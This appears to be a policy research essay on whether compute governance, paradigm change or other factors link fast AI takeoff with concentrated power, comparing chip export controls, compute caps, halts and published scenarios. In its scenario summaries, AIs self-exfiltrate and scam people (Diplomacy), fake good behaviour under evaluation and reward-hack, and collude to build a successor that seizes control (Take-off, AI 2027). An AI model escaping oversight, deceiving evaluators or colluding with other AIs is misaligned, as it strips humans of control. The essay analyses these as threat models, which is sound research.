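In this model, the leader could stop for 12 months before the follower caught up. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which would take a 44 per cent cut in its compute, raises this to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9 months, so better secrecy might protect a lead more than chip controls do. But the 81 per cent comes from assumptions about how long catching up takes, which nobody has measured.

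Export controls fail the direction test because they concentrate power without changing the leader's pace much. They could speed the leader up slightly by leaving more chips for its country. They could also slow takeoff if the leader used its longer lead to pause for testing.

### What American chip controls have done

US policy has changed direction several times since the spring of 2025. The Trump administration stopped AI chip exports to China that April. Three months later it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

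In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, also began to consider sales of more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Until then it had in effect presumed it would refuse them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

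Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The BIS records, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved chips as not shipped. In July the head of BIS told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia received some licences but has reportedly stopped shipping H200s to China.

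Chinese companies held 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly equivalent to 1 million H100 chips. If each approved chip counts as one H100, delivering all 879,000 would have nearly doubled that. Under Gan's square-root rule, Chinese research would then have become almost 40 per cent faster. Delivering all 3.4 million chips would have more than quadrupled China's computing power and doubled the pace of its research.

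Chinese developers can also get computing power indirectly. Besides the smuggling through Malaysia, the House committee alleges that Nvidia's licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which may have sent some of the chips to China. A Chinese company could also legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026).

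On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against such renting. Chip exporters and data centres must now check whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need licences to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

Despite the controls, China's best open-weight models are only three to six months behind the American frontier by Raschka's and CAISI's measures. China may have better unreleased models.

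This gap is surprisingly small for a country with so few chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a fourteenth as much AI computing power as the five largest American owners. If research depended only on chips, the Chinese companies would progress at about a quarter of the American pace and fall further behind every month. Copying, rented chips and efficient research must make up for much of the shortage. The gap might still be smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure by how much.

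Many members of Congress want stricter controls than the White House does. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licences for certain chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would also make the administration notify Congress before exports go ahead, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

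China is preparing controls of its own. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps. Chinese AI spreads mainly in these ways, so the draft in its present form would do little to concentrate power.

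### Licences above a compute threshold

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission for any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations. With a threshold of 10²⁶, Grok 4 would have needed a licence. Universities and small companies could continue their work without one.

If every review takes three months, the leader and its followers each lose three months when they reach the threshold, so their ranking stays the same. If the government refuses all licences, the leader has to wait at the threshold while its followers catch up, which slows takeoff and spreads power. But if the government licenses only a few trusted companies, takeoff is slower and power is more concentrated. Licensing therefore passes the direction test only when it holds the leaders back while followers catch up.

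A fixed threshold also becomes weaker over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but then it has to supervise many more developers.

A bill that Anthropic has been circulating in Congress would give the government less power than a licensing system. Under the leaked draft, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Unlike a model awaiting a license, a model under this bill could go to market before the court ruled. In a takeoff of a few weeks, the ruling might come too late.

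### Why developers race without a common cap

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan compares a race between three companies with a common cap on how much compute every developer may use to make AI more capable. The takeoff begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
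|---|---|---|---|
| Race between three companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The model's results follow from such assumptions and are not forecasts. Other forecasters give much lower risks. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent.

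The companies race because each one bears only part of the danger it creates but keeps all the benefit of arriving early. Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay would have to make the takeoff before a company would accept it:

required reduction = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

N is the number of companies, which is 3 here, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. The factor k, 7.5 per cent, measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and p is the winner's share of the industry's value, one half. The result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. If the companies decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction in danger of only 0.25 per cent, because they would count all the danger and one of them would get the winner's share anyway.

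A promise by one company reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule for all three. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this fall is 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule.

Voluntary safety audits don't slow the race either. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and independent audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, each company gains as much from speeding up as before.

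In Gan's model, takeoff also gets faster with more competitors, lasting about 28 months with two companies, 18 with three and just under 15 with four. This runs against the pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power. In the model, each new company brings its own chips, so the effect could be weaker if the companies had to share a fixed supply.

### A cap can narrow the gap

In Gan's model of the race, a company's chance of winning depends only on how much earlier or later it arrives than the others. If a cap delays three equal companies by the same amount, takeoff is slower, but each company still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

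Copying changes this. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the gap between a leader and a follower moves towards a steady level:

eventual gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) ÷ share of the gap copied each month

Suppose copying closes 15 per cent of the gap each month, the leader gains 2 points a month, and the follower's own research adds 0.8 points a month.

| | Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | Eventual gap |
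|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 0.8 | 8 points |
| Export controls cut the follower's compute to a quarter | 2 | 0.4 | About 11 points |
| A cap cuts everyone's compute to a quarter | 1 | 0.4 | 4 points |

The cap halves both the pace of progress and the gap, so it passes the direction test. But the gap halves only if developers can copy as easily as before. If the cap also halved the rate of copying, the gap would stay at 8 points.

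One country's cap does not bind foreign rivals. If American companies followed Gan's common rule and used only 0.06 per cent of their compute for capability research, a foreign follower six months behind would overtake them after about 14 months. The American companies would need to use at least 0.85 per cent to stay ahead until the end of takeoff.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would be a very strict domestic cap, outlawing superintelligent AI, banning systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pausing advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law. If it did and other countries kept developing advanced AI, the United States would lose its lead. Whether power then spread more evenly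 would depend on whether the country that overtook it also had close rivals.

### Limiting both danger and delay

A regulator that fears foreign rivals may want to limit how dangerous AI becomes without delaying it too long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for doing this.

| Rule | What it requires | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research | What developers use their chips for |
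| Pause that favours customers | All compute serves customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Pause that favours safety | Compute for capability research moves to safety research | That capability research has stopped |
| Older research models | AI research uses models from several months earlier | Which models researchers use |
| Safety floor | Some compute moves from customers to safety research | What developers use their chips for |
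| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe stays below a limit | The danger itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

Rules that fix shares of compute make the length of takeoff predictable, but the danger depends on how well safety research goes. A risk ceiling fixes the danger instead, so the delay, and therefore takeoff speed, would depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

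In Gan's example, development may take at most 30 months: the usual 18 plus a 12-month delay, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17. If that research worked only half as well as Gan assumes, the reduction would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep to both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

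One policy that can meet both limits starts with a year of only safety research, during which the developer's computing power quadruples. The developer can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest to continue safety research. The policy meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, but customers get no service until takeoff ends after 30 months.

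Risk ceilings can backfire if a foreign follower keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a ceiling reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late in takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. The ceiling both slows takeoff and spreads power more evenly.

### An international halt has a time limit

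The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause in AI development that would bind the two main rivals, the United States and China. They would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its chips, inspectors would count them, and developers could train models only in audited data centres.

The halt holds only if neither side gains by cheating. Gan illustrates this with a payoff of 2.5 to each country for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 for an open race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the average payoff from cheating is

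0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Cheating is then no more beneficial than keeping the agreement. Inspectors don't need to be certain of catching a cheater, but they have to catch it before it overtakes the leader.

The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the halt, because the world keeps making chips. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of the halt it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months their burden on each country exceeds the agreement's benefit. Halving that burden delays this point to almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause the AI Futures Project proposes. The benefits and burdens are illustrative values, so the exact dates matter less than the trend.

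The extra chips also make a later takeoff faster. In Gan's model, a developer that restarts at full speed after a one-year halt completes the takeoff in about 11 months, compared with 18 without the halt. After a two-year halt, it needs 6.5 months. A halt that stops training but not chip production builds up a hardware overhang. To prevent this, states would have to stop the growth of computing power as well, which would also keep the time available to inspectors from shrinking.

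The halt passes the direction test while it lasts, because it delays superintelligence and prevents either state from gaining a decisive advantage. Without the halt, a race could be faster and more likely to have a single winner.

A halt also requires inspectors to find hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones may also be detectable, but researchers have paid little attention to how well a state could hide a data centre.

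### If training needs few chips

These instruments all depend on powerful AI needing many chips. This is true today, since compute explains most of the performance of the best models. But Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be within reach of tens of thousands of actors. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

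A gaming GPU that performs 100 trillion useful calculations a second would do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year of training, some 30,000 times fewer than a licence threshold of 10²⁶. Byrnes expects researchers to use ten data-centre chips in practice, but that is still a thousandth of the 10,000 that outsiders can detect. Export controls would fail as well, because every country already has enough chips.

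Byrnes thinks that progress towards this paradigm depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results online. He considers a law against this too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help these researchers, who can present their work as a safer alternative. Compute governance could also bring a paradigm change closer, because strict limits on large training runs would give developers a reason to look for algorithms that need fewer chips.

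Compute rules would be more useful if, as Greenblatt expects, the first version of the new paradigm needs large clusters. Governments might then have a year or more to slow it down before small groups could afford the method.

Under a paradigm like the one Byrnes expects, even a strict international halt on large training runs would not prevent a fast takeoff. Compute governance can therefore explain the link between takeoff speed and the concentration of power only if AI continues to need a lot of hardware.

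### Do the rules come before takeoff?

Governments have so far tended to regulate chips in response to AI progress. Johnson links the November 2026 rule to growing concern about AI's abilities in hacking and designing biological weapons. BIS skipped the usual public consultation and put the rule into effect three days after announcing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). But companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the new licences, which is longer than a ten-week takeoff would last.

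Concentration also influences governance, since a few states can control the supply of chips only because production is already in few hands. An agreement to halt is harder to enforce between equals, because a follower with as many chips as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Gan estimates that preventing that follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The rules that would keep takeoff slow are therefore harder to maintain if power is already widely spread.

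Compute governance can be a common cause of takeoff speed and the concentration of AI power only if it is in place before takeoff begins. The AI Futures Project's plan leaves six years between the agreement in 2029 and the pause in 2035. Governments that waited for an alarming jump in AI's abilities would have to agree on limits, count the chips and train inspectors while the leader was increasing its lead.

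## Which variable fits the published scenarios best?

Published scenarios offer a second way to test the candidates, although they only show what their authors find plausible.

The comparison below covers fifteen scenarios. Seven are the takeover scenarios ranging from "brain in a box" to the Production Web. The others are *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's national project, Byrnes's brain-like AGI and five scenarios from a European think tank.

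### *AI 2027* and the European scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over more and more of its own development. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI's help, and a year later they improve three times as fast. Other companies are three to nine months behind. Export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company is about six months behind, so the Chinese government nationalises AI research.

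*When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage in which, by November 2027, 400,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest AI work together almost as a single mind. In the ending where the race continues, this AI and its Chinese counterpart agree to build a joint successor, which takes control from humanity.

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and small open models spread around the world. In Big AI, AI agents improve steadily but still need supervision, and five American companies dominate the market because they control the chips, the cloud services and the customers.

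*Diplomacy* begins with rapid AI progress. Then an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer can shut it down. The scare leads the United States and China to restrict the release of stronger models. In one ending, dozens of countries agree on a licensing system.

In Arms Race, both countries run secret national projects. China steals the weights of American models and catches up for a while, but by 2028 the United States is ahead again and may be months from superhuman AI. China then demands a pause, and the story ends in either a war over Taiwan or a nuclear standoff followed by an uneasy truce.

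In Take-off, AI automates AI research, and an American and a Chinese company both release extremely capable systems within about a year of the first claim to have reached AGI. One ending is a prosperous world run largely by many AIs. In the other, the AIs have conflicting goals and, to avoid fighting one another, build a single successor called Descendent, which replaces them all.

### The comparison

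In the table, a takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about two years. Diplomacy is classed as slow because its agreements stretch progress over many years. Arms Race is classed as fast because only war or a truce stops a rapid takeoff. Polarity is the number of AI systems or of the organisations that control them, so Big AI, with its five companies, is multipolar. Take-off has two rows because its endings differ in polarity.

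"Ample" hardware means the leader has, or can buy, enough chips to use its software on a large scale. "Software" in the bottleneck column means better software is enough to keep progress going.

| Scenario | Speed | Polarity | Paradigm change | Openness | Hardware | Bottleneck | State role | Compute rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | Unipolar | Not stated | Not stated | Ample | Software | Not stated | Not stated |
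| Flash economy | Fast | Multipolar | Not stated | Open | Not stated | Software | Weak | Not stated |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | Unipolar | Not stated | Closed | Ample | Not stated | Racing | Not stated |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Multipolar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weak | Not stated |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Multipolar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weak | Not stated |
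| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Multipolar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weak | Not stated |
| Production Web | Slow | Multipolar | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weak | Not stated |
| *AI 2027* | Fast | Unipolar | No | Closed | Ample | Software | Racing | Export controls |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | Fast | Unipolar | No | Closed | Ample | Software | Racing | Not stated |
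| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | Fast | Unipolar | Yes | Closed | Ample | Software | Weak | Ineffective |
| Plateau | Slow | Multipolar | No | Open | Scarce | Data | Weak | Ban on large open models |
| Big AI | Slow | Multipolar | No | Closed | Scarce | Chips | Supportive | Ban on large open models |
| Diplomacy | Slow | Multipolar | No | Closed | Ample | Software | Cooperating | Limits or licences |
| Arms Race | Fast | Multipolar | Not stated | Closed | Scarce | Software | Racing | Export controls |
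| Take-off, many AIs | Fast | Multipolar | No | Open | Ample | Software | Racing | Not stated |
| Take-off, one successor | Fast | Unipolar | No | Open | Ample | Software | Racing | Not stated |

Some table entries are simplified. The table lists Byrnes's decisive system as closed because he expects it to stay unreleased, but he also expects researchers to publish their early ideas. The hardware and bottleneck entries for brain in a box follow the classic scenario described in *Foom & Doom 1*, in which a small team with very little computing power builds an AI that improves itself.

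Twelve of the sixteen rows fit the pairing. The four mixed rows are the flash economy, the soft takeoff that leads to a decisive strategic advantage, Arms Race, and the Take-off ending with many AIs.

If a variable explains the pairing, one of its values should occur with fast, unipolar takeoffs and the rest with slow, multipolar ones. The values expected with fast, unipolar takeoffs are a new paradigm, closed research, ample hardware, a software bottleneck, racing states, and no effective limit on training. The next table shows how often each variable correctly predicts speed, polarity, and both, excluding scenarios that don't specify that variable.

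| Variable | Rows that state it | Speed right | Polarity right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm change | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Openness | 11 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Hardware | 11 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Bottleneck | 11 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| State role | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Compute rules | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

For comparison, somebody who guessed "slow and multipolar" every time would be right in seven of the sixteen rows.

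State role sorts the most rows correctly, but four of its ten successes are the slow takeover scenarios in which governments fail to stop the spread of AI. Weak regulation wouldn't make progress slow, so these successes are probably coincidental. Without those four rows, state role sorts six of the remaining eleven correctly, slightly fewer than hardware or the bottleneck.

Hardware and the bottleneck fit the scenarios equally well, partly because they overlap. Better software can keep progress going only if there are enough chips to run it, so a scenario with a software bottleneck usually has ample hardware too. The bottleneck predicts speed best, with Diplomacy the only exception, but it predicts polarity no better than openness does.

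Paradigm change sorts only half of its rows correctly. Its score rises to nine of fifteen if every sudden jump counts as a paradigm change and every gradual scenario counts as having none. But the seven takeover scenarios define a fast takeoff as a sudden jump, so explaining takeoff speed this way would be circular.

Paradigm change also fails a rough version of the screening-off test. In seven rows, the scenario explicitly involves no new paradigm. All three slow scenarios in this group are multipolar, and three of the four fast ones are unipolar. Speed and concentration therefore still go together when the paradigm stays the same, so another variable must explain the pairing in these stories.

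### How far to trust the counts

Changing a single judgement can alter the ranking. Big AI is multipolar if we count companies but almost unipolar if we count countries. Counting countries would make it a mixed scenario, and paradigm change, hardware, the bottleneck and state role would each lose one success. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place their five European scenarios on axes for speed and concentration, but they acknowledge that neither axis is precisely defined and that the placements are approximate.

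Most of these stories also don't describe a complete takeoff. AI never gets far beyond human ability in Plateau or Big AI, and war or a truce interrupts Arms Race. The speed in these stories is the pace of AI progress, which may not predict how a later takeoff would go.

The sixteen rows are clearly not independent opinions, because their authors read and advise one another. Kokotajlo came up with the soft takeoff scenario, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and gave feedback on the European scenarios, so he had some part in eight of the rows. Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Davidson, who studied the three feedback loops, advised the European team too. The team used projections from *AI 2027* as upper limits for its own estimates of computing power, though it stresses in its acknowledgements that the advisers don't necessarily endorse the result.

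Authors also choose assumptions that fit together. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI speeds up AI research threefold and whether one developer leads by at least a year. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after expert feedback.

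One of the discarded combinations was an arms race without automated AI research, which was excluded on the assumption that governments would treat AI as a security priority only if it was improving very quickly. This exclusion is part of the reason that racing states and fast progress occur together in these scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, similarly combined six uncertainties into five futures, which were meant to be individually coherent and to contrast strongly with one another.

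Detail makes a scenario useful but also less likely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes this trade-off and defends working out specific hypotheses even when each one is improbable. He and his co-authors tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises and received feedback from over 100 people. They still chose the second ending partly to show a more hopeful outcome.

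### Do the rivals explain the exceptions?

A variable that doesn't explain why takeoff speed and concentration of power tend to go together may still explain the exceptions. In the "flash economy" scenario, a breakthrough makes takeoff fast, but developers share or leak the technology before one group can monopolise it. If the first company kept its software secret, the same breakthrough could lead to something like the "brain in a box" scenario.

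In the soft takeoff scenario, by contrast, power becomes concentrated despite gradual progress because a government or research group brings research together, keeps its discoveries secret and builds a strong lead.

The two newer exceptions also depend on who can use the best methods. In Take-off, the Chinese company UnboundAI releases two of its three new models openly, because it fears a world dominated by American firms. In Arms Race, China steals what it can't download, which for a while gives it the access that open release would have given it.

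The Centre for Future Generations gives an unusually clear account of how openness entered one of these scenarios. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models while the Centre was writing, and it then added a Take-off ending with a more widely distributed group of developers. The releases changed the Centre's view of how many developers could keep up, but the scenario still had a fast takeoff.

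Openness correctly predicts the polarity of three of the four mixed rows. It misses only Arms Race, which the table lists as closed even though the secrets leak. We should expect this from a variable that affects polarity much more than speed. Openness can distinguish the flash economy from brain in a box, but it can't explain why fast takeoffs are usually unipolar.

Perhaps the bottleneck determines takeoff speed and the openness of research determines polarity. A software bottleneck would then produce a fast takeoff, unipolar if research is closed and multipolar if it is open. This rule correctly predicts six of the ten rows that list both variables. The bottleneck alone also predicts six correctly, since adding openness corrects two errors but introduces two new ones.

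The rule would get eight right if we counted theft as openness in Arms Race and counted countries instead of companies in Big AI. Both changes are defensible, but someone trying to rescue the rule after seeing the results would also make them. The table therefore only weakly supports the idea that the pairing needs two variables.

If two variables are at work, there must still be a reason why research is so often closed when software sets the pace of progress. Fast progress may itself encourage secrecy, in which case fast-moving developers would share their research only if they had a special reason to.

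### A sharp takeoff without a new paradigm

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why takeoff is fast in *AI 2027*. They start with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the programming of the best human engineer much faster and more cheaply. They then estimate how long human researchers would need for each later step, and how much AI would speed up the work. They assume that training never uses more computing power than it did for the superhuman coder.

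| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI at the start | Dates in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 times | March to August 2027 |
| From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | August to November 2027 |
| From superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 times | November to December 2027 |

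The calculation for each step is roughly

calendar time = time for humans alone ÷ average speed-up

In the first step, the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 as the AI gets better. If it averages about 13, four years of human work take between three and four months. Over all three steps, AI does more than a century of human work in nine months.

These numbers rely heavily on judgement. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the same group, full automation of coding comes three to five years later than in the earlier model. This delay mainly affects when takeoff begins, not how long it lasts.

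In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a six-month lead over China. When research runs at 25 times the normal pace, that lead equals 12.5 years of human research, unless China also copies much faster than before. Spies in the scenario steal algorithmic secrets all the time, but Chinese leaders think they may get only one chance to steal the model weights, which are a much larger file.

If this story is possible, a takeoff can be fast and unipolar without a paradigm change. Paradigm change could still be a common cause of both features, just as bad food can be a common cause of illness in Reichenbach's theatre troupe even if the actors sometimes fall ill for other reasons. A new paradigm could cause some fast, unipolar takeoffs while automated research causes others. But the more routes there are to such an outcome, the less of the pairing of speed and concentration paradigm change can explain.

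*AI 2027* also allows for new kinds of AI. It counts paradigm shifts, such as the move from game-playing systems to language models, as a form of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. For example, existing methods might need too much data, or might work only when a computer can check the answers. Researchers would then have to invent a new method, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take humans around five years.

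Language models could therefore discover the next paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubts this in *Foom & Doom 1*, because he expects language models to remain useful research tools, like programming software or a search engine. He adds that it would hardly matter to him if they did, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. It does matter for the comparison, because if automated research leads to the new paradigm, the paradigm change results from a takeoff that has already begun.

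A coherent story also isn't evidence that its mechanism would work. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, but researchers need chips to test them. If chips are scarce and other physical limits also apply, AI has to automate the economy gradually, including the chip factories, and takeoff lasts decades. This slower version assumes the same AI paradigm and differs only in the bottleneck.

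### Is the bottleneck a rival or a mechanism?

Paradigm change might affect takeoff only by removing bottlenecks. In Byrnes's account, chips and research effort would hardly limit progress after the change. He expects training a system from scratch to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because the method would need little computing power and developers could spread the work over many chips.

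*Foom & Doom 1* compares three views of how AI will learn a new job, such as controlling a robot. Many economists expect people to do the necessary research, while researchers who focus on language models expect AI to do it. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, because a brain-like AI could work out how to use the robot within hours, as a person can.

If he is right, there is a causal chain:

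paradigm change → weaker bottleneck → fast takeoff and concentrated power

Paradigm change would then work through the bottleneck. We can't tell from correlations whether the bottleneck is a mechanism of paradigm change or a rival to it, so we have to ask what else could change the bottleneck.

In *AI 2027*, automated research makes up for the shortage of human researchers. In Plateau, developers run out of good training data, and takeoff never happens. In Big AI, computing power becomes the main limit. None of these changes requires a new paradigm. Seven rows have no paradigm change, so that variable can't explain any differences among them, but sorting them by bottleneck still places five correctly.

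The reverse test is much weaker because only Byrnes's scenario explicitly includes a new paradigm, and that scenario has the same speed, polarity and bottleneck as *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's scenario. In these three cases, once we know that software alone can drive progress, learning that it belongs to a new paradigm doesn't change the predicted outcome. A scenario in which a new paradigm still needed huge clusters, as Greenblatt expects, would be a better test.

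In its European scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations calls a factor "upstream" if it mainly acts through another one. It considers both overcoming the shortage of training data and increasing the supply of chips upstream of automated AI research, and it left them out of its nine core factors to avoid counting the same influence twice. By the same reasoning, a list of candidate causes should not treat paradigm change and the bottleneck as fully separate.

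Removing the bottleneck is therefore one way that paradigm change has its effects, unless something other than a new paradigm removes it, in which case it is a rival explanation. Paradigm change may also have effects that don't depend on the bottleneck. For example, it could give the first developer a method that nobody else understands, even if the work still took years, or it could change the AI's goals.

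### Alien goals as a third effect

Byrnes predicts that a new paradigm would make takeoff faster and more concentrated, and AI goals more alien, meaning that developers didn't intend them and most people would find them bizarre. A common cause that explains all three effects would be more convincing than one that explains only two.

He argues that, unlike language models, a brain-like AI would not learn by imitating people. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created although nobody had taught them a language with grammar. A language model with no grammatical text in its training data would not invent grammar. An AI that needs no human examples to become capable is also less likely to end up with human values.

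Alien goals aren't closely tied to speed or polarity in the takeover scenarios. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, AI systems develop goals unrelated to their training targets, but takeoff is slow and multipolar. Brain in a box has one version with such goals and another in which the AI faithfully pursues a badly chosen target, such as maximum production. All seven scenarios involve harmful goals of some kind by definition, so they can't show whether harmful goals are less common when takeoff is slow.

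Take-off shows how alien goals could arise without a new paradigm. Developers reward their AIs mainly for completing long tasks, and the AIs learn to behave well whenever someone is evaluating them. A small team suspects that the AIs' real goals have drifted, but its lie detectors rely on older models that may have the same problem. After Descendent takes over, it colonises hundreds of star systems for purposes humans can't understand.

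A data shortage could push language models towards the kind of learning that worries Byrnes, because developers rely more on reinforcement learning when good human text runs out. Diplomacy assumes that models trained this way often find tricks that earn the reward without doing the job, and that they become more deceptive as they improve. But a data shortage slows takeoff in Plateau, so it would not produce all three effects together.

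State rivalry also makes alien goals more dangerous by giving people less time to find them. In Take-off, governments and companies postpone safety work because they consider a delay of six months unacceptable. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes a similar British scenario, in which the United States controls the best AI, China is close behind, and neither side gives safety much priority. The AI systems in that scenario have hidden goals that they picked up by accident during training, not from the rivalry.

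The other rivals have weaker links to alien goals. Openness lets people remove safeguards or train models for crime and terrorism, but those are human goals. Spare hardware lets an AI with alien goals run more copies, but doesn't explain where those goals come from. Compute rules can even hinder safety research. In one ending of Diplomacy, the United States and China forbid the release of stronger models, leaving outside researchers with only older ones to study.

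Speed itself may be the most serious alternative to paradigm change. The Centre for Future Generations considered a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI goes from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre left this out of its core factors because it thought the main effect was to make misaligned goals more likely. If that is right, anything that speeds up takeoff enough also makes misaligned goals more likely, because researchers have less time to notice and correct them.

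Paradigm change still offers the most direct explanation, because it changes how AI acquires goals. Whether this favours it over its rivals depends on how much language models themselves come to rely on rewards instead of imitation.

### What surveys can add

A survey could show whether experts who expect a fast takeoff also expect concentrated power. No well-known survey seems to have asked the same people about both and published how their answers correlate.

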